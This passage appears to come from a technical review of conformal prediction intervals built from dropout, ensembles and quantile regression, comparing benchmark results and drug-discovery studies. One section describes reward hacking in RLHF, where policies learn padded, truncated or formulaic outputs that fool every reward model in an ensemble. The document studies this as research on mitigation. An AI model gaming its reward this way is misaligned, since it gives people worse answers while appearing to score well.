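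The deep ensemble's intervals were wide on the ship and robot data because its predictions were much worse than the single network's. Its R² was 0.74 on the ship data and 0.70 on the robot data, compared with 0.99 and 0.88 for the single network.

Dewolf and colleagues found no clear best model. The random forest's constant-width intervals were narrower than those of every calibrated neural network on seven of the ten data sets, usually because its point predictions were more accurate. On tabular data like these, a better predictor can reduce the width more than a better scalar can. Any scalar also has little room to improve the intervals on the student data, where an interval that ignores the features would have a width of 3.24.

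### The cost of calibration data

Models that were already close to 90% coverage tended to do better without calibration, because they could train on twice as much data. On the robot data, uncalibrated quantile regression had 90.8% coverage and an average width of 0.86. When Dewolf and colleagues trained it on half the data and calibrated it on the other half, the width rose by about a quarter, to 1.08. On the student data, the uncalibrated deep ensemble had 90.1% coverage and a width of 2.96, compared with 3.03 after calibration.

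This is a better argument for a smaller calibration set than for leaving calibration out, because a user can't tell in advance which models will be well calibrated. Using 75% of the training data for training and 25% for calibration reduced the average interval width by 7% without significantly changing coverage. When Dewolf and colleagues calibrated on the training data itself, the coverage of some models fell sharply.

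### Which score the benchmark used

The benchmark may provide little evidence about dividing the error by u(x). For models that produce an interval, Dewolf and colleagues present the additive correction used in conformalised quantile regression. They mention dividing by a measure of spread as another option, but in describing the experiment they don't specify which score they used for each model.

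The dropout results look more consistent with the additive correction. On the student data, calibration increased the average width of the dropout intervals from 0.75 to 3.10, which almost exactly matches the constant-width intervals. An additive correction would produce this result because about three-quarters of the final width would be the same for every input. If u(x) varied by 25% of its mean with no relation to the errors, dividing the errors by it would widen normal-error intervals by about 8%. The close match could still be a coincidence, since a weakly informative u(x) might offset that widening.

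If the correction was additive, the comparison understates how much the quality of the dropout spread could help or hurt the intervals. The two models that predict noise are less affected, because their raw intervals were already about the right width.

### Is quantile regression usually better?

The tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates, as described earlier, reports that quantile regression usually works better than a scalar. An imaging comparison with two of the same authors, Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, supports this, but it didn't include any of the five perturbation scalars. It compared four ways to train a network to predict an interval for each pixel:

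- predict the size of the error
- predict the standard deviation of a normal distribution
- predict a probability for each of 50 possible pixel values
- predict two percentiles

Dropout and ensembles were outside its scope.

Angelopoulos and colleagues multiplied the raw lengths above and below the prediction by a common factor. They chose the factor so that, with 90% probability over the calibration set, the intervals would contain at least 90% of pixels on average. This guarantee is stricter than marginal coverage and needs a safety margin. For n calibration images and 90% probability, the simplest margin is √(ln 10 / (2n)). With 100 images it is 10.7 percentage points, more than the 10% allowance for misses, so the experiments used tighter statistical bounds.

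The comparison of all four methods used two tasks. One was to reconstruct how white blood cells delay light, using 1,800 training images and 100 for calibration. The other was to reconstruct knee scans from a quarter of the usual measurements, with 27,993 training images and 3,474 for calibration. Quantile regression gave the smallest average intervals on both tasks, and its miss rate varied least between narrow and wide intervals. A third task, with fly-brain images, used only quantile regression because the data set took up 26 terabytes.

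The normal-distribution method failed to train properly on the cell images at either learning rate, so its poor result there partly reflects an optimisation problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues considered quantile regression and predicting the error's size the two strong methods, and recommended quantile regression because its intervals can be asymmetric and it performed better in their tests.

Romano, Patterson and Candès, who introduced conformalised quantile regression in 2019, also reported that it tended to give shorter intervals than other conformal methods, including those that scale scores by a predicted error size. The predicted error size is also learned from true values, so their comparison does not test perturbation either.

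*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (EPICSCORE) includes a useful comparison across 13 tabular data sets. Its main measure is the average interval score, which for 90% intervals is

width + 20 × (distance from the true value to the interval)

where the distance is zero if the interval contains the value. An interval from 6.0 to 8.0 scores 2 if the true value is 7.5, and 2 + 20 × 0.3 = 8 if it is 8.3. Lower is better, and the penalty makes narrow intervals costly when they miss by a lot.

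One group of methods in this comparison calibrated a neural network's point prediction, and another calibrated quantile regression with CatBoost, which is based on decision trees. On eight of the 13 data sets, the neural network with intervals scaled by a predicted error size had a lower score than conformalised quantile regression. On the power plant data, even the network's constant-width intervals scored 19.7, against 39.2 for quantile regression. These results show that the choice of model can easily reverse the usual ranking, but because the underlying models differ, they are not evidence that scaling is the better method.

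### EPICSCORE: modelling the score

EPICSCORE works with any conformal score, such as the absolute error, and has four steps:

1. Train the predictor and divide the calibration set into two parts.
2. Use the first part, D, to fit a Bayesian model of the score s at each input x. F(s | x, D) is the model's probability that the score at x is at most s.
3. Replace each score in the second part with F(s | x, D), its position in the predicted distribution.
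4. Take the usual conformal quantile of these positions, t, and report f(x) plus or minus F⁻¹(t | x, D).

The predicted distribution combines both kinds of uncertainty through an average over the model's parameters θ:

F(s | x, D) = ∫ F(s | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

For a fixed θ, the distribution describes how errors scatter. Averaging over θ also accounts for uncertainty about that scatter. In the neural-network version, each dropout pass gives one predicted distribution, and the method averages them. Dropout perturbs a second network that models the score, not the network that makes the prediction.

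For example, suppose the errors at an unfamiliar input are normal with mean zero, but half the dropout passes predict a 90% quantile of 0.5 for the absolute error and the other half predict 2.0. The average of those quantiles is 1.25, but the 90% quantile of the averaged distribution is 1.56, so disagreement between passes widens the interval.

If the predicted distribution of the score is normal with mean m(x) and standard deviation v(x), the half-width is m(x) + z × v(x), where z is the normal quantile for t. The formula given for this case instead shifts the centre of the interval by m(x), which doesn't follow from the paper's general definition.

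The experiments used 50 random splits, with 40% of the cases for training, 40% for calibration and 20% for testing. The table gives the change in interval score, where a negative number is an improvement. The change is measured against constant-width intervals from the same kind of network in the two left-hand columns, and against conformalised quantile regression in the other two.

| Data set | Predicted error size vs constant width | EPICSCORE with dropout vs constant width | Ensemble spread vs quantile regression | EPICSCORE with dropout vs quantile regression |
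|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | −4% | −6% | −2% | −8% |
| Bike rental | −14% | −16% | −4% | −4% |
| Concrete strength | +6% | −6% | +1% | −5% |
| Power plant output | −1% | −1% | −10% | −13% |
| Electric | −4% | −4% | −5% | −20% |
| House prices | −23% | −27% | +2% | −14% |
| Medical survey | −16% | −32% | −1% | 0% |
| Protein structure | −6% | −9% | 0% | −2% |
| Student achievement | +23% | +1% | +2% | +1% |
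| Superconductors | −19% | −22% | −2% | −7% |
| Wave energy | −13% | −21% | −3% | −24% |
| Red wine | +6% | −4% | +1% | 0% |
| White wine | 0% | −2% | −3% | −3% |

Scaling by a predicted error size beat the constant-width interval on nine data sets, but was 23% worse on the student data. A network predicts the error size after training on the predictor's training-set errors, which can be misleadingly small if the predictor has overfitted. EPICSCORE uses held-out errors and was nearly as good as the constant-width interval on the student data. Its improvement on other data sets is therefore partly due to better data for learning the errors, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of averaging over dropout passes.

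The ensemble column is the closest of these comparisons to a test of a perturbation scalar. It shows results for UACQR-S, Rossellini and colleagues' method, which starts from quantile regression and multiplies the conformal correction by the ensemble's standard deviation instead of using the same correction everywhere. UACQR-S usually improved the score, but by more than 5% only on the power plant data. A related method, UACQR-P, chooses a percentile of the ensemble members' predictions. It did worse than ordinary conformalised quantile regression on all 13 data sets, possibly because, as noted earlier, no percentile can go beyond the most extreme member.

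### CLEAR: separate weights for noise and disagreement

The total variance of a deep ensemble adds predicted noise and disagreement with equal weight. This is reasonable if both are correctly calibrated, but disagreement is often too small. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, give each part its own weight:

half-width = γ₁ × a(x) + γ₂ × e(x)

Here a(x) is the aleatoric part and e(x) is the epistemic part. The method can use different values above and below the prediction, so its intervals need not be symmetric.

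The user sets the weights by trying more than 4,000 ratios λ = γ₂/γ₁ between 0 and 100. For each ratio, ordinary conformal calibration of the scalar a(x) + λe(x) gives γ₁. The user keeps the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, which is proportional to the interval score.

If two molecules both have an a(x) of 0.6 but disagreements of 0.2 and 0.4, their combined scalars are 0.8 and 1.0 when λ is 1, so the second molecule's interval is 25% wider. When λ is 5, the scalars are 1.6 and 2.6, and the second interval is 63% wider. Ordinary calibration of one combined scalar couldn't change the ratio of the two widths. Azizi and colleagues add the two parts directly, rather than adding their variances, for simplicity, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

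In their main experiments, Azizi and colleagues estimated epistemic uncertainty by refitting a model 100 times on random resamples of the training data. Most of these models were based on decision trees, not neural networks. They estimated aleatoric uncertainty with quantile regression fitted to the residuals. They used 17 data sets, with ten random splits of each, and a coverage target of 95%. To compare interval widths at equal coverage, they rescaled each method's intervals to exactly 95% coverage on the test set.

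On average, intervals based only on the epistemic part were 17.5% wider than CLEAR's, and those from ordinary conformalised quantile regression were 28.3% wider, but those from quantile regression fitted to the residuals were only 3% wider. Most of the improvement over ordinary quantile regression therefore came from fitting the residuals instead of the targets, which doesn't need an ensemble. Underfitting the residuals gives, at worst, a roughly constant-width interval around a good prediction, whereas underfitting the targets can make the interval badly wrong. CLEAR's advantage over the residual version was larger on quantile loss, at 9.4%, which suggests that the epistemic part did more to make intervals wide in the right places than to reduce their average width.

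Azizi and colleagues also used a deep ensemble for the epistemic part and a neural network that predicts many quantiles for the aleatoric part. CLEAR's intervals were on average 28.6% narrower than those based on the ensemble alone and 13.4% narrower than those based on the quantile network alone. These averages imply that the ensemble's intervals were roughly a fifth wider than the quantile network's. The result therefore supports using quantile regression rather than ensemble spread, and also supports combining the two.

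In a simulation with constant noise, quantile regression on the residuals had good coverage where training data were plentiful but too little where they were sparse. Intervals based on the spread of the resampled models had slightly too little coverage where data were plentiful and were too wide elsewhere. CLEAR, which combines the two methods, had coverage close to the target across the whole range.

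A case study on house prices in Ames, Iowa, tested how the weights respond to the data, with a 90% target:

| Data available | λ | Ratio of epistemic to aleatoric width |
|---|---|---|
| 2 features | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| All features | 14.45 | 7.7 |
| All features, half the training data | 17.97 | 14.1 |
| All features, a fifth of the training data | 100 | 250 |

The ratio changes in the expected direction, since fewer features leave more unexplained noise and fewer examples leave the model less certain. However, λ = 100 is the largest value in the search, so the best ratio may be higher. λ also depends on the scales of the two parts, so a large value can mean that the ensemble's raw spread was too small.

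With two features, CLEAR's intervals averaged $95,177 wide, compared with $104,741 for conformalised quantile regression and $107,880 for the epistemic part alone. With all features, CLEAR's averaged $55,910 and those from the epistemic part alone $57,594, with almost identical quantile losses, so a second weight helps little when one kind of uncertainty dominates.

For their main results, Azizi and colleagues chose λ and calibrated γ₁ on the same cases, so the ordinary coverage guarantee doesn't apply. The bias should be small because there is only one extra setting and the calibration set is reasonably large, and they report a similar pattern when they used separate cases for the two steps. They had at least 150 calibration cases and warn that overfitting could be a problem with fewer.

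Both CLEAR and EPICSCORE outperformed UACQR-S. On the airfoil data, which both studies used, CLEAR improved on UACQR-S's interval score by 44%, and the dropout version of EPICSCORE improved on it by 7%. The studies used different base models and coverage targets, so these figures don't show which method is better.

### Conformalised dropout

*Robust Uncertainty Quantification Using Conformalised Monte Carlo Prediction* (Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu, 2023) combines dropout with quantile regression. The network predicts the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the method averages each over many dropout passes, then moves both ends of the interval outward by a conformal constant. The algorithm, as printed, uses dropout variance only to decide when to stop, ending the passes once the variance has changed very little for several in a row. Stopping early reduced the average number of passes on the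 Boston house prices from 1,000 to about 500 and halved the running time. The printed algorithm does not scale the intervals by dropout variance, although *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that way.

The table gives the coverage of 90% intervals on five data sets.

| Data set | One quantile network | Average over dropout passes | Conformalised quantile regression | Conformalised dropout |
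|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 23.5% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| Shellfish age | 47.9% | 86.0% | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Blog comments | 70.3% | 86.1% | 90.7% | 95.7% |
| Concrete strength | 20.6% | 71.5% | 90.3% | 93.4% |
| Protein structure | 49.1% | 81.9% | 94.8% | 96.1% |

Bethell and colleagues treat the higher coverage as an improvement, especially for safety-critical uses. But a user who wants 96% coverage can request it from any conformal method, and the extra coverage normally requires wider intervals. Bethell and colleagues don't tabulate widths, and their plot of some of the Boston predictions shows slightly wider intervals for conformalised dropout, so the experiment doesn't establish that dropout makes intervals more efficient.

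The printed algorithm may also explain why the coverage is too high. It includes dropout passes for new cases but not in the step that computes the calibration scores. If those scores came from the single network, whose raw intervals were much too narrow, the conformal constant would be too large for the wider dropout intervals. This would break the earlier rule that the user must treat calibration and new cases alike. The published code may differ from the printed algorithm.

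The calibration sets were also very small, at 2% of the test set. The Boston data contain 506 cases in total, so the calibration set had at most ten, barely enough for a finite 90% interval. Even with ten, long-run coverage varies by about 8 percentage points from one calibration set to another.

Schweizer and colleagues also describe conformalised Monte Carlo, which finds the shortest range that contains a chosen share of the dropout predictions, then widens it by a constant. Unlike a standard deviation, it can follow a lopsided distribution. But it shares the weakness of other additive corrections when the raw dropout range is far too narrow.

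Schweizer and colleagues argue that most work of this kind pairs one predictor with one score, which makes it hard to tell whether the predictor or the score is responsible for a result. Their framework can pair dropout, ensembles or quantile regression with any score, and it finds the ends of the interval numerically. Comparing the additive and ratio scores for the same dropout network on tabular data would answer the question that the benchmark by Dewolf and colleagues leaves open.

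### Intervals from generated samples

Conformal methods for generative models often keep the samples themselves instead of reducing them to a standard deviation.

*How to Trust Your Diffusion Model*, by Teneggi and colleagues, works on denoised photographs of faces and on abdominal CT scans. For each pixel it starts from a range of sampled values, then widens the ranges until they contain enough of the true pixel values. The method extends the risk-controlling calibration that Angelopoulos and colleagues used, which has a single correction factor for the whole image. The extension allows a different correction for each group of pixels and chooses the corrections to minimise the average interval length. As in the earlier two-group example, this can leave the hardest pixels with less coverage than the others.

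*Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples* instead puts an interval of the same size around each sample and returns the union of these intervals, which may have gaps. Schweizer and colleagues note that this works well when the distribution of true values has several peaks.

The potency example shows how much a union of intervals could help. Suppose half of all assays give values around 6.4 and the other half around 7.6, each with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. A symmetric 90% interval around the mean of 7.0 has a total width of 1.46 and includes a middle region where measurements almost never fall. Two separate intervals, one around each peak, need a total width of only 0.66. Intervals around a limited number of samples would be somewhat wider, because the samples don't fill the peaks evenly. If the true values have a single symmetric peak, a union has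 no advantage over an ordinary interval.

CLEAR could also use generated samples for its aleatoric part and an ensemble for its epistemic part. Azizi and colleagues list diffusion models among the possible noise estimators, but the experiments described above used quantile regression for the aleatoric part.

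## Tests on data that differ from the calibration data

The coverage proof assumes that a new case's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. This assumption fails when new cases come from a different distribution. The network's errors are usually larger on unfamiliar inputs, so the share of new scores above q exceeds the bound in the proof.

Suppose the errors are normal and the calibration set is very large. If a shift doubles the errors, constant-width 90% intervals cover 59% of new cases. Intervals scaled by u(x) still cover 90% if u(x) doubles too, because the scores don't change. If u(x) grows by only 50%, they cover 78%.

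Perturbation scalars might therefore preserve coverage where the proof doesn't guarantee it, but a user needs labels from the new distribution to check that u(x) has grown enough. It may not have, because the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues found can shrink a spread while the errors grow.

A small share of unfamiliar cases can reduce coverage only slightly. If 95% of new cases still follow the calibration distribution, 90% intervals cover at least 85.5% of all new cases, even if they miss all the unfamiliar ones.

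### Twelve image data sets

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, measured how much coverage prediction intervals lose under distribution shift. They used 12 image data sets, each with one number to predict: eight original sets and four variants of the two synthetic ones. They tested ten methods with a 90% coverage target, calibrating them on validation images from the same distribution as the training images.

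The table shows three of the five methods that give an interval for every input: constant-width conformal intervals, the spread of five networks that each predict a single number, and a "Gaussian ensemble" of five networks that also predict the noise variance.

| Quantity to predict | Change in the test images | Constant width | Ensemble spread | Gaussian ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | none | 91% | 90% | 90% |
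| Number of cells, tails | counts of 1–200 instead of 51–150 | 55% | 50% | 59% |
| Number of cells, gap | includes counts missing from the middle of the training range | 64% | 68% | 71% |
| Angle of a chair | none | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Angle of a chair, tails | 0–90° instead of 15–75° | 62% | 61% | 62% |
| Angle of a chair, gap | includes the missing 30–60° | 66% | 75% | 73% |
| Wealth of a region | other African countries | 87% | 87% | 87% |
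| Volume of a heart chamber | full heart instead of contracted heart | 60% | 71% | 80% |
| Area of a brain tumour | other scans, chosen at random | 89% | 88% | 87% |
| Area of a skin lesion | Australia instead of Austria | 71% | 74% | 82% |
| Area of cell nuclei | other hospitals | 84% | 81% | 55% |
| Area of buildings | rural Austria instead of two American cities | 64% | 77% | 81% |

All five methods covered 90% or 91% on the two data sets without a shift, and none reached 90% on the other ten. Gustafsson and colleagues also built intermediate versions of two synthetic shifts, and coverage fell step by step as the shift grew. They saw similar patterns with 80% and 95% intervals.

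In the "tails" variants, the intervals must have missed nearly every chair at an angle outside the training range. If the test angles are spread evenly, two-thirds of them lie within that range, so intervals that covered 90% of those chairs and none of the others would have 60% coverage overall. The three methods in the table had 61% or 62%. The same calculation gives 45% for the cell counts, where actual coverage was 50% to 59%. Coverage was higher when the values left out of training were in the middle of the range, so the methods worked better between familiar values than beyond them.

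On the six real data sets, coverage averaged 76% for constant-width intervals, 80% for the ensemble spread and 79% for the Gaussian ensemble. The heart images give the best evidence that an ensemble can adapt its intervals. The Gaussian ensemble's intervals were 16% narrower than the constant-width ones on validation images, yet they covered 80% of the test cases, compared with 60% for the constant-width intervals. More accurate predictions may explain part of the higher coverage, but the intervals probably also widened where the errors grew.

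The ranking reversed on the nuclei data. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why methods with varying interval widths did badly there. But the plain ensemble's widths also vary, and its coverage was 81%. Coverage was 59% for a single network that predicts its own noise and 68% for quantile regression. So the cause is more likely the learned part of the width, which these networks fitted to tissue prepared and stained at other hospitals.

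### The correction these intervals used

Gustafsson and colleagues applied the additive correction from conformalised quantile regression to a raw interval, which for the ensembles was f(x) ± 1.645u(x), so their benchmark doesn't test scaled intervals. When the raw spread is too small, this correction weakens the interval's response to a shift.

Suppose u(x) is 0.2 on familiar inputs, where 90% of absolute errors are below 1.0. The raw half-width is 0.33, so calibration adds 0.67. If a shift triples both the errors and u(x), 90% coverage requires a half-width of 3.0, but the calibrated half-width grows only to 1.66. If the errors are normally distributed, coverage falls to 64%. It would fall to 42% with constant-width intervals and stay at 90% with intervals scaled by u(x).

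The plain ensemble could therefore have lost a lot of coverage in this benchmark even if its spread had grown as fast as its errors. The published tables give interval widths only for validation images, so they don't show how much the spread grew. Dividing the same errors by the same spreads would be a simple and useful follow-up.

### Refusing to predict

A user can also decline to give an interval for inputs that look unfamiliar. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this by refusing any test image whose uncertainty exceeded that of 95% of the validation images.

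Two measures of uncertainty were tried with the Gaussian ensemble. The first uses features from each network's hidden layers. A mixture of normal distributions, fitted to the features of the training images, assigns a low density to unfamiliar features. The second measure is the disagreement between the five predicted means. The table gives coverage among the images that received an interval, with the share of images that received one in brackets.

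| Data set | No refusals | Refusal by feature density | Refusal by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells, tails | 59% | 88% (54%) | 66% (75%) |
| Number of cells, gap | 71% | 90% (49%) | 68% (91%) |
| Angle of a chair, tails | 62% | 90% (65%) | 75% (77%) |
| Angle of a chair, gap | 73% | 91% (65%) | 79% (77%) |
| Wealth of a region | 87% | 87% (94%) | 85% (87%) |
| Volume of a heart chamber | 80% | 80% (65%) | 76% (69%) |
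| Area of a brain tumour | 87% | 87% (99%) | 88% (98%) |
| Area of a skin lesion | 82% | 83% (84%) | 82% (78%) |
| Area of cell nuclei | 55% | 55% (88%) | 56% (95%) |
| Area of buildings | 81% | 85% (69%) | 84% (57%) |

Feature density worked almost perfectly on the synthetic images. It rejected about half of the cell images and a third of the chair images, roughly the share with values outside the training range. It barely helped on real images, where it rejected 35% of the heart images, for example, without improving coverage on the rest. Gustafsson and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that real images may need a better model of which images resemble the training data.

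Refusing inputs with high disagreement sometimes lowered coverage, for example from 80% to 76% on the heart images. This can happen because these inputs also get wide intervals, which may already contain the true value. Refusing them leaves the inputs with narrow intervals.

### Molecules with new scaffolds

Badkul and Xie (2025), in *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*, tested scaled intervals and raw dropout intervals on predictions of how strongly molecules bind to proteins. They used 350,400 measurements from ChEMBL on a logarithmic scale like pIC50. They split the data by scaffold, the framework of rings and links at a molecule's core, so that the test molecules had different scaffolds from the training molecules.

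Badkul and Xie's network has four small sub-networks, or experts, and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes to the prediction. Each expert outputs a mean and a noise variance. Badkul and Xie divided the errors by u(x), which was either the disagreement between the experts' means or the average predicted noise.

| Method | Coverage on new scaffolds | Average full width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dropout, 50 passes | 16% | 0.37 |
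| Raw expert disagreement | 48% | 1.49 |
| Raw predicted noise | 40% | 1.07 |
| Constant-width conformal | 91% | 3.97 |
| Scaled conformal, two versions | 91% | 4.03 and 4.76 |

The dropout intervals were less than a tenth as wide as the constant-width ones. But Badkul and Xie never calibrated them, so the 16% reflects the arbitrary scale of dropout as well as the shift. Dropout ranked the test molecules by error about as well as the best expert measure, with an AUSE of 0.59 against 0.58, although the two values aren't strictly comparable because dropout ran on a network without the experts. Conformal calibration might have turned the dropout spread into useful intervals.

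Scaling did not make the intervals narrower on average. The labels for the two versions of scaling appear to be swapped between two of the paper's tables, so it is unclear whether scaling by disagreement or by predicted noise gave the narrower intervals. An interval 4 units wide means a factor of 100 in either direction, which is a lot of uncertainty for a chemist choosing between molecules.

The 91% coverage is weak evidence that conformal intervals keep their coverage under a severe shift, because the new scaffolds seem to have made prediction only a little harder. When Badkul and Xie split the data at random instead, the coverage of the raw expert intervals was only slightly higher, at 52% and 42%, and the scaled intervals had similar widths. Badkul and Xie report coverage near the target for both common and rare scaffolds, but some of the rare ones had little more than ten molecules,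 too few to measure coverage to within several percentage points.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

Badkul and Xie name weighted conformal prediction as a next step. It can restore the guarantee if the mix of inputs changes in a known way while the distribution of true values at each input stays the same. Let w(x) be the frequency of input x among new cases divided by its frequency among calibration cases. The method changes only the choice of q:

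1. Give each calibration score the weight w of its input, and give the new case its own weight.
2. Divide all n + 1 weights by their sum.
3. Starting from the smallest calibration score, add up the weights until they reach 1 − α. The score at that point is q.
4. If the calibration weights never reach 1 − α, q is infinite.

With equal weights, this is the ordinary method. In the proof, given the n + 1 cases in no particular order, each case's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight, instead of being the same for all.

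In the earlier example, two equally common groups have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and constant-width 90% intervals have a half-width of 3.85. If 90% of new cases come from the noisy group, coverage falls to 82%. The correct weights, 1.8 for noisy cases and 0.2 for quiet ones, raise the half-width to 4.78 and restore 90% coverage. Intervals scaled by the true standard deviation need no weights, because they cover 90% of each group whatever the mix.

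Users rarely know w(x), but they can estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from unlabelled new ones. If there are equal numbers of both, an input's weight is p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's estimated probability that the input is new. The weight is 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99, so when p is close to 1, a small error in p changes the weight greatly.

Large weights also make the intervals less useful. With 99 calibration cases whose weights average 1, any new case with a weight above 11 gets an infinite 90% interval. When the new inputs don't overlap with the calibration inputs at all, as when the new images show 180 cells and no calibration image shows more than 150, no calibration case can represent the new one.

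Weights don't help if the true values change instead of the inputs. If a laboratory adopts a new assay that reads 0.5 units higher for every molecule, the inputs stay the same, so every weight is 1 and the intervals don't change. Only labels from the new assay would reveal the problem.

### When optimisation causes the shift

Selecting inputs by their predicted score also makes them differ from the calibration data. Suppose a network scores 16 equally good candidates with independent normal errors, and each has a correct 90% interval. If the user picks the candidate with the highest score, its interval contains the true value only 44% of the time, because the network probably overestimated that candidate. An attacker can also choose inputs to distort an uncertainty estimate, as Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*.

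Language-model training includes a much stronger form of this selection. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. The language model then trains to produce responses with high scores. Beyond some point, the scores keep rising while quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

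Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether disagreement between reward models could prevent it. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. Each ensemble had five of these, which started from the same pretrained model but had different random seeds. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R₅:

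- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance

If five models give one response scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9, its mean is 5 and its variance is 4. If all five give another response 4.5, the first still ranks higher by mean score, but only because of one model. The second ranks higher by lowest score, and also by the mean minus λ times the variance (4.5 against 3 with λ = 0.5).

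In one experiment, Coste and colleagues used the policy to generate up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score from the ensemble of reward models. Using the lowest score or penalising variance did not lead to overoptimisation. Using the mean score did when they flipped a quarter of the training preferences to imitate human disagreement. Ensembles improved the final quality over a single reward model by up to about 75% with this noise and by about 30% without it.

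Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. Without an ensemble, that penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced quality.

Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement between the reward models during reinforcement learning. With noisy preferences, the variance between models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean reward, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. The variance responded to the shift during training, and penalising it kept the policy closer to responses on which the models agreed.

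### Errors that every reward model shares

By the 1994 identity, the variance leaves out any error that all members share, so penalizing the variance doesn't penalize that error. Suppose a careful answer has a true quality of 3, and five models score it 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A padded answer has a true quality of 2, but every model scores it 3 because they all overrate length. Both mean scores are 3. With λ = 0.5, the penalty lowers the careful answer's score to 2 and leaves the padded answer's at 3, which pushes the policy toward the worse answer.

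Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this kind of error in practice, using human preferences and factuality labels. They varied how much the reward models had in common by pretraining five language models with different seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuning each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data.

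The differences between reward models appeared once they were used to guide a policy. When two reward models with different pretraining were each used to choose the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time on the summarisation and dialogue tasks. Reward models with the same pretraining had more errors in common, and overrated the responses that one of them had chosen. Reinforcement learning further reduced the agreement between reward models, particularly when the penalty for moving away from the original policy was weak.

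Ensembles of separately pretrained models therefore worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than single models. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. All the ensemble members rewarded these habits, so the habits could not be detected from disagreement among the members.

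The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the more optimistic result, from Coste and colleagues, may depend on their artificial preferences. They generated these preferences with a model and added random noise, to which different networks are likely to respond differently. Human preference data can contain regular patterns, such as a link between length and approval, that every network learns.

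Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that training on comparisons determines only the difference between two responses' scores, so each model can add any constant to its scores for a given prompt. If one model scores two responses 1 and 2 and another scores them 11 and 12, both models give the same difference, but the variance of each response's score across the models is 25. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

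Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives all members one shared network with a separate linear output layer for each, and uses the lowest score. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with separate linear output layers. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights for each member, so the members can differ inside the network as well as at its output. Other researchers average the weights of several reward models into one, which can make the scores more reliable on unfamiliar responses but leaves no disagreement between models to penalise.

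## Applied studies in chemistry, medicine and physical simulation

Chemists and doctors often have only a few dozen to a few hundred labelled cases for calibration. The studies in this section scale intervals by dropout spread, disagreement between models or distance from the training data. None tests input noise, adversarial changes or generated samples. They all use existing measurements, past treatment plans or computed energies, so they show how the intervals would have performed but don't show what happened when someone relied on them.

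### Drug potency

The potency study by Cortés-Ciriano and Bender is an early example of scaling conformal intervals by dropout spread. They divided the error by e^u(x), where u(x) was the standard deviation of the predictions from 100 dropout passes. Most of their 24 data sets held about 500 to 5,000 molecules. They randomly split each set 20 times into 70% training, 15% validation and 15% test data. They mostly used 80% intervals.

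The intervals were reported to be valid because the share of true values inside them correlated almost perfectly with the chosen confidence level (R² above 0.99). But coverage that was always five percentage points too low would also correlate perfectly with the confidence level, so a high correlation doesn't rule out a constant shortfall.

Coverage may fall short here because the validation molecules both determined when training stopped and served as the calibration set. This breaks the rule that calibration cases must not influence the network. The effect is probably small. If the choice of stopping point made the validation errors 3% smaller than errors on new molecules, 80% intervals would cover about 79% of normally distributed errors.

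The comparison method was a random forest, which averages many decision trees and uses the spread of their predictions as u(x). Its intervals were about as wide on average as the dropout intervals, but varied more in width. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender consider it an advantage that dropout avoided very wide intervals. But they also found that the dropout spread followed the error less closely than the forest's spread did, so the dropout intervals gave less information about which predictions to trust.

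The exponential score makes the widths even more alike. If u(x) rises from 0.1 to 0.4 log units, the interval becomes only 35% wider, whereas dividing by u(x) itself would make it four times as wide. The dropout intervals may therefore have been close to constant-width intervals, a baseline that Cortés-Ciriano and Bender did not include.

The retrospective screening exercise mentioned earlier used potency thresholds from 5 to 9. Dropout and the forest found similar numbers of truly potent molecules and made similar numbers of false selections. This supports dropout as a workable alternative to a forest, but it doesn't show that scaling by the spread improved the selection.

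Prospective tests, in which chemists use the predictions to choose molecules and then measure them, were rare at the time. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender (2019), in *Concepts and Applications of Conformal Prediction in Computational Drug Discovery*, list eleven studies from 2014 to 2017, none of which included a prospective experiment. They also cite their own finding that exchangeability fails when a model trained on inactive molecules gives intervals for active ones. Drug discovery often involves this shift, because chemists look for molecules more potent than those they already have.

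### Corrosion in molten salt

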